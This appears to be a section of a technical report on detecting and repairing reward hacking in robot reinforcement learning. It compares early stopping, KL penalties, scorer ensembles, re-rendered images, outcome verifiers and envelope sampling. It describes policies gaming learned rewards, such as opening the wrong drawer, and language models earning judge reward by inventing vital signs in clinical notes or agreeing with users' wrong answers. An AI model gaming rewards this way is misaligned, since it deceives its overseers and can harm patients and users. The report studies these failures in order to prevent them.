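The designer should decide which difference the hardware test has to detect. At the rates Luo and colleagues observed, confirming the difference in wrong-object failures between Robometer and completion training (24.2% against 10.0%) takes about 110 trials per reward, ignoring variation between training runs, and they ran 120. Confirming the difference in success (17.5% against 20.0%) would take about 3,800. A hardware test of ordinary size can therefore detect a large increase in a particular failure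 but can't show that two policies succeed equally often.

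## Repairing a reward that is being gamed

A designer who catches a policy gaming its reward can either optimise less or change the reward. Optimising less works when gaming sets in late, because she can stop while the policy is still improving. Optimising less would not have been enough in the drawer task, because successes and wrong-object failures rose together from the first checkpoint. She would have to change the reward so that opening the wrong drawer no longer earns reward.

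### Harder search with a learned score

The most detailed evidence on optimising less comes from planning at run time, not from fine-tuning. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, start with a policy cloned from demonstrations and never change its weights. At each control step, a planner makes 256 noisy copies of the policy's plan for the next 20 steps, simulates them, and scores each with a learned reward. Plan i gets a weight proportional to

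exp(Ĵ_i / λ)

where Ĵ_i is its score. The robot executes the first action of the weighted average, and the planner starts again from the new state. The weights have the same form as the solution for the KL penalty, with λ in place of β. A low λ means hard search, because nearly all the weight goes to the plans with the highest scores.

The scorers are small networks trained on pairs of short recordings, each with a label for the better one. Crowd workers labelled the pairs for two simulated walking robots. For the tasks with a simulated arm, the labels came either from a program that made occasional mistakes or from Bakshi and Bose themselves, who compared clips side by side. The table shows the true return, which is the total true reward in an episode, with successful runs in brackets:

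| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
| Gentle search, learned score | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
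| Hard search, learned score | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |

In the worst case, hard search cut the true return by 76%, from 898 to 216, and the drawer never opened. Yet the scorers matched 75 to 97% of the held-out labels, and the scorer that matched the most did worst in planning. Searching on the true reward helped on every task except Hopper, where the robot fell too late for a 20-step plan to include the fall, so part of the loss on Hopper is not due to gaming.

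With the human-label scorer, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. The human labels failed because the labeller could not tell apart 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never did when they used only the pairs the labeller had decided, also in their true order. A planner compares plans that differ slightly, so it depends on the close calls that a person skips.

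Agreement on held-out labels doesn't test these close calls. The drawer scorer with 500 labels agreed with the labels on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's own 256 plans correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. A scorer that used camera images had nearly the same held-out agreement, and hard search on it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

### A bound on the loss and a rule for stopping

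Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how misleading a score can be. Let Δ be the true gain from using the planner's weights instead of equal weights, and let Δ̂ be the gain according to the scorer. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ σ · s

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the plans. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't count, because it doesn't change the weights. The distance moved, s, is the standard deviation of the weights after scaling them to average 1 (the square root of the χ² divergence). Without search, s is zero, and it is about 16 when one plan out of 256 gets all the weight.

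The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The gap between the two gains is the average, over all plans, of (weight − 1) times (error − average error). The size of this average can't exceed the product of the standard deviations of the weight and the error.

The planner can therefore guarantee a true gain of Δ̂ − σ·s and no more. In this constructed example, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the planner divides its weight equally among the best plans:

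| Plans kept out of 256 | Distance s | Apparent gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 1.0 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 1.27 | +0.40 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 1.97 | +0.03 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | −5.2 |

The apparent gain keeps rising, but the guarantee peaks and then falls sharply. The actual outcome is usually better than the guarantee, which assumes the errors fall on the worst possible plans.

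To get the best guarantee, the planner gives each plan a weight of max(0, (Ĵ_i − c)/λ), where the cutoff c makes the weights average 1. It then lowers λ until

λ · s = σ

and searches no harder. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores themselves, no search can guarantee a gain, and the planner should weight all plans equally.

The designer still has to estimate σ. Bakshi and Bose take 100 pairs of the planner's own plans, rank each pair by true return, and count the share c₁₀₀ that the scorer orders the same way. They then calculate

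ρ = sin(π · (c₁₀₀ − 0.5)) and σ = (standard deviation of the scores) · √(1 − ρ²)

If the scorer gets 67 pairs right, ρ is 0.51 and σ is 86% of the standard deviation of the scores. If it gets 50 or fewer right, the planner doesn't search.

With this rule, the arm succeeded in all 50 runs on the drawer and all 50 on the plate. Its return was only 86 to 94% of the cloned policy's, so on these tasks the rule mostly prevented harm. With the human-label scorer, the rule never allowed a search, so the arm kept opening the drawer. The rule beat the cloned policy on Hopper (539 against 502) but scored lower on HalfCheetah (357 against 412). In a window-opening task, where ordinary hard search already helped, the more cautious rule produced a smaller gain.

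The rule can't detect a bias that the scorer shares with the person who ranks the 100 pairs. When one of the two researchers ranked them for a scorer trained on his own labels, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With his colleague's rankings, the planner barely searched and succeeded in all 10. Both researchers had called about 70% of the pairs ties, which made the scorer look better because the remaining pairs were easier. Correcting for the ties also restored 10 successes out of 10.

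The bound holds for any reweighting of behaviour, including fine-tuning, but it may be too loose to be useful for fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned drawer policies moved about 185 nats per rollout from the initial policy, which is so far that the bound allows practically any loss. Bakshi and Bose also tested only simulated robots, usually with 10 runs per setting.

### KL penalties and early stopping

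In fine-tuning, a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting point in pursuit of the reward. The evidence on whether this improves performance is mixed. *MAGNIFIED* (2026) fine-tunes a multimodal language model to plan vehicle motion. Removing the penalty made the model plan less well and resemble the demonstrations less. A penalty weight of 0.1 led to the fewest overlaps with other objects and departures from the road, and heavier weights did less well.

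*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found the opposite for a diffusion policy that steers a mobile robot. Removing the KL penalty improved performance, probably because the policy could then adapt to obstacle layouts that were rare in its training data. The designers limited changes to the policy in other ways, by clipping each update and freezing much of the network. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), which trains on a benchmark's official success check, also uses no KL penalty. None of these experiments compares gaming with and without a penalty, so they don't show whether it prevents gaming.

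The drawer experiments offer more direct evidence, and it is discouraging. The two selectors that Luo and colleagues trained with GRPO already had a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, but still ended up opening the wrong drawer in most rollouts. A heavier penalty would have slowed the change but not reversed it, since outcomes with above-average rewards become more likely even under weak optimisation.

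The direction of the KL penalty also matters. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tunes OpenVLA with KL(π0 ‖ π) instead of the usual KL(π ‖ π0). The reversed version mainly penalises a policy for dropping actions that the initial policy π0 would take, whereas the usual version penalises actions that π0 would rarely take and so better discourages a new exploit.

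Early stopping has the same limitation as a KL penalty. In their second drawer study, Luo and colleagues measured these average changes during training on Robometer, in percentage points:

| Iteration | KL divergence per decision (nats) | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

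Stopping at iteration 10 would have avoided most of the additional wrong-object failures, along with most of the additional successes.

Stopping early is more useful when success peaks and then falls, as it did with Chen and colleagues' confidence reward. A repaired reward may also need a limit on training steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trained new policies on rewards corrected with human feedback. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used, so the paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as the repair.

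### Penalising disagreement between scorers

An ensemble is a group of separately trained scorers. A cautious ensemble subtracts the standard deviation of their scores from the average, so a behaviour earns less when the scorers disagree about it. If five scorers give 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.60 and the cautious score is about 0.35.

Bakshi and Bose tested this with five scorers under hard search. On the drawer with 500 program labels, the method raised the true return from 504 to 801, and the arm succeeded in all 10 runs. It didn't help on the plate, where the return was 406, against 436 for single scorers. With human labels, the drawer opened in 1 of 10 runs. Scorers trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

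An ensemble of Robometer and RoboReward would probably have failed on the drawer task for the same reason, because both overrate opening the wrong drawer.

Other designs use different measures of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) adds disagreement between three simulated annotators to disagreement between models. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) compares one reward model's forward and backward estimates of progress, which tend to diverge in unfamiliar scenes. It divides the gap between the two estimates by their average, so estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.67, while 0.62 and 0.58 give 0.07. When this value is large, the method changes the reward more cautiously.

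When reward estimates disagree, caution isn't always the best response. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model learned mathematics from several unreliable judges. Spreading the policy over the behaviours favoured by different plausible rewards worked better under this noise than subtracting the disagreement from the reward.

### Re-rendering the scene without the wrong object's movement

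Changing the reward is more promising when the designer knows what the policy is exploiting. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure earns its score because the camera shows a drawer opening. Luo and colleagues remove that evidence from the images before the reward model scores them:

1. During the rollout, the simulator saves its state at each of the eight moments that Robometer will see.
2. After the rollout, software restores each saved state and returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position.
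3. The simulator renders the camera image again.
4. Robometer scores the eight new images with the original instruction.

For "open the middle drawer", the upper and lower drawers return to their starting positions, while the robot and the middle drawer stay where they were. The method doesn't require labels or retraining Robometer.

Three training runs on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 ± 4.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by +1.9 ± 3.7 points. These results were almost the same as those from training on the simulator's completion measure. In the stacking arrangement where training on Robometer had led the robot to stack the decoy, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks fell to zero.

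On the physical arm, the re-rendered policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training, a difference of 13.3 ± 10.0 points. The success rates were similar, at 18.3% and 17.5%. But Luo and colleagues ran the re-rendered policies after the other trials instead of alternating them, so a change in the set-up could explain some of the difference.

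A control experiment confirms that returning the objects matters. When the software re-rendered the images without moving anything back, three stacking runs ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks out of 128, and a drawer run ended with wrong-object failures in 26% of rollouts.

Training must take place in a simulator, because nobody can return a real cabinet to its earlier state for each image. The trained policy can then run on a physical robot, as it did in this study. The method also depends on the robot having no good reason to move other objects. If it must first push a cup aside to reach the drawer, the new images would show the cup back in the way, perhaps overlapping the arm. Luo and colleagues didn't test such a task.

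### Two simpler repairs that failed

Subtracting Robometer's score under a competing instruction, such as "open the top drawer", requires no simulator, but as described earlier, the difference usually ranked successes below wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward whenever an object that the instruction didn't name moved by more than 1 mm. This removed the reward from most successes too, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successful rollouts had nudged another drawer. After training, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 and wrong-object failures fell from 72 to 29, with most rollouts ending in neither. Re-rendering avoids this problem because it gives no credit for moving the other drawer but doesn't penalise it either. A threshold looser than 1 mm might have worked better, but the paper reports no results for one.

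### Training a verifier on labelled outcomes

An outcome verifier is a classifier trained to recognise success in one task. For the drawer, Luo and colleagues trained a logistic classifier on 384 rollouts, 91 of them successes, labelled using the simulator's drawer positions. Its input was a summary of the policy's own camera features at the end of the rollout and how they had changed since the start. The drawer positions were not part of the input.

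The verifier gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12, so the four-step check would pass it. Starting from the same policy in the second drawer study, training had these effects, in percentage points:

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +8.4 | +3.8 ± 3.0 |
| Verifier | 6 | +15.8 ± 3.6 | −1.2 ± 2.6 |
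| Robometer × verifier | 5 | +15.5 ± 3.6 | −0.6 ± 2.8 |

Multiplying Robometer's reward by the verifier repaired it, but training on the verifier alone worked equally well. In the selector experiments, the verifier alone produced 55 and 53 successes out of 64, with no wrong-object failures.

The main drawback is the time spent labelling. If a person needs half a minute per video, labelling the 384 drawer videos takes about three hours, and each new task needs its own verifier. The stacking verifier had versions trained on 456 and 2,536 labels. The choice of rollouts probably matters as well as their number. Of the 384 drawer rollouts, 288 came from earlier rounds of policy training, so the verifier's training data included mistakes that optimisation encourages.

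*Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) also trains on real successes and failures, but uses the resulting scores to choose between predicted futures while the robot is running. This raised average success by 11% on real tasks and 5.9% in simulation. As with the planner study, these gains don't show what would happen if a policy were trained on the scores.

### Hard negatives for a general reward model

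A designer who wants one reward model for many tasks can retrain it on hard negatives, which are failures that look like successes. Luo and colleagues recommend using videos in which the robot performs the instructed action on another object in the same scene as hard negatives.

Relabelling successful videos with instructions they don't fulfil can create failure examples. *CounterAlign* (2026) chooses replacement instructions that are moderately similar to the original. If the original is "open the middle drawer", "pick up the cup" would be too easy to reject. "Open the central drawer" would be too similar, because the video still fulfils it and the failure label would be wrong. "Open the upper drawer" is useful, but it differs from the original by only one word, so an automatic similarity limit might discard it. The designer should check that the filter keeps such pairs.

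Training on negative examples has not solved the problem so far. *RoboReward* trains on relabelled videos partly to make the model attend to the instruction, but Liang and colleagues found that in cluttered scenes it often gave five out of five when the robot handled the wrong bowl. They report 55% better performance with Robometer after 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. However, Robometer was also trained on mismatched instructions and still confused the drawers. Luo and colleagues did not retrain either model, so it is unknown whether the negative examples they recommend would stop the gaming.

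### Choosing which rollouts to label

Labels are most useful on the kinds of episodes the policy will produce once it is optimised. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 labels, ran their planner with it, and used another 250 labels on the resulting episodes. Under hard search, the true return on the drawer task rose from 504 to 834, with 8 successes in 10 runs. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, with 10 successes in 10 runs, compared with a return of 898 for the cloned policy. This was the most effective repair they tested.

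Fine-tuning can use the same idea repeatedly. In *π∗0.6* (2025), a VLA attempts the task, people label the outcomes and sometimes correct mistakes, and a network that predicts future success is retrained on all the data so far. The policy then learns from that network's estimates, and the cycle can repeat. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) similarly updates a learned success probability with rollouts from the policy in training. Such updates can correct an exploit after it appears, but every round needs new rollouts with reliable outcome labels.

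*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling to find exploits before the final training run. The method assumes that the true reward is within a certain distance of the proxy. For each output, it takes the highest probability that training on any reward within that distance could give it. It then scales these maximum probabilities to sum to one, which gives the envelope, and people label samples from it.

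In practice, the designer first trains a policy on the flawed proxy and samples from that policy. She keeps less likely outputs with a higher probability than very likely ones, which makes the sample more varied. She then corrects the proxy with the labels and trains again from the initial policy. The method rests on this bound, written with the report's β:

loss from using the corrected proxy ≤ C · V / (2β)

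The loss is measured in the KL-penalised objective. V is the variance of the remaining error on the labelled distribution, and C is the largest ratio between an output's probability under a policy trained on any plausible reward and its probability under that distribution. The envelope minimises the worst-case C.

In one experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes, and its judge rewarded notes that contained vital signs, even invented ones. Another model revised the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training when the eight labelled notes came from the initial model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

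In a second experiment, a judge rewarded agreeing with a user's wrong answers, which the initial model did only 3.1% of the time. Collecting every relevant label took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the initial model.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested only language models, and their clinical experiment used a large model in place of physicians. The assumption that the proxy is close to the true reward usually can't be verified. On a physical robot, sampling from a policy trained on a flawed reward could also be dangerous. The benefit is small when the exploit is already common. The initial drawer policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of rollouts, so eight random rollouts would have a 70% chance of including at least one example.

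### Matching the repair to the symptom

| Symptom | Repair | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success peaks and then falls | Stop early or increase the KL penalty | Regular tests of the true outcome | Chen and colleagues observed such a peak; results for KL penalties are mixed |
| A run-time planner does worse as it searches harder | Limit the search with 100 ranked pairs | An independent person to rank them | Bakshi and Bose: safest rule tested, in simulation only |
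| Scorers disagree about the highest-scoring behaviour | Subtract their disagreement | Training and running several scorers | Bakshi and Bose: helped in one arm setting and failed in two |
| The policy earns reward by moving an unnamed object | Re-render with that object returned | A simulator and extra rendering | Luo and colleagues: worked on two simulated tasks and in 120 hardware trials |
| The same failure, but no way to reset objects in the images | Train an outcome verifier | Hundreds of labels per task | Luo and colleagues: worked in six drawer runs, with labels from a simulator |
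| The score barely changes when the instruction names another object | Retrain with the same action on different objects | New data and a retrained reward model | Luo and colleagues recommend it but did not test it |
| Training produces an exploit that was rare at first | Label rollouts from the optimised policy, or use envelope sampling | An extra training run and new labels | Bakshi and Bose: helped a planner; Dandapanthula and colleagues: helped language models |
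| The robot stands still to collect a quality reward | Pay for quality only after success | No quality signal from failed attempts | The arithmetic of the reward, given a reliable success signal |
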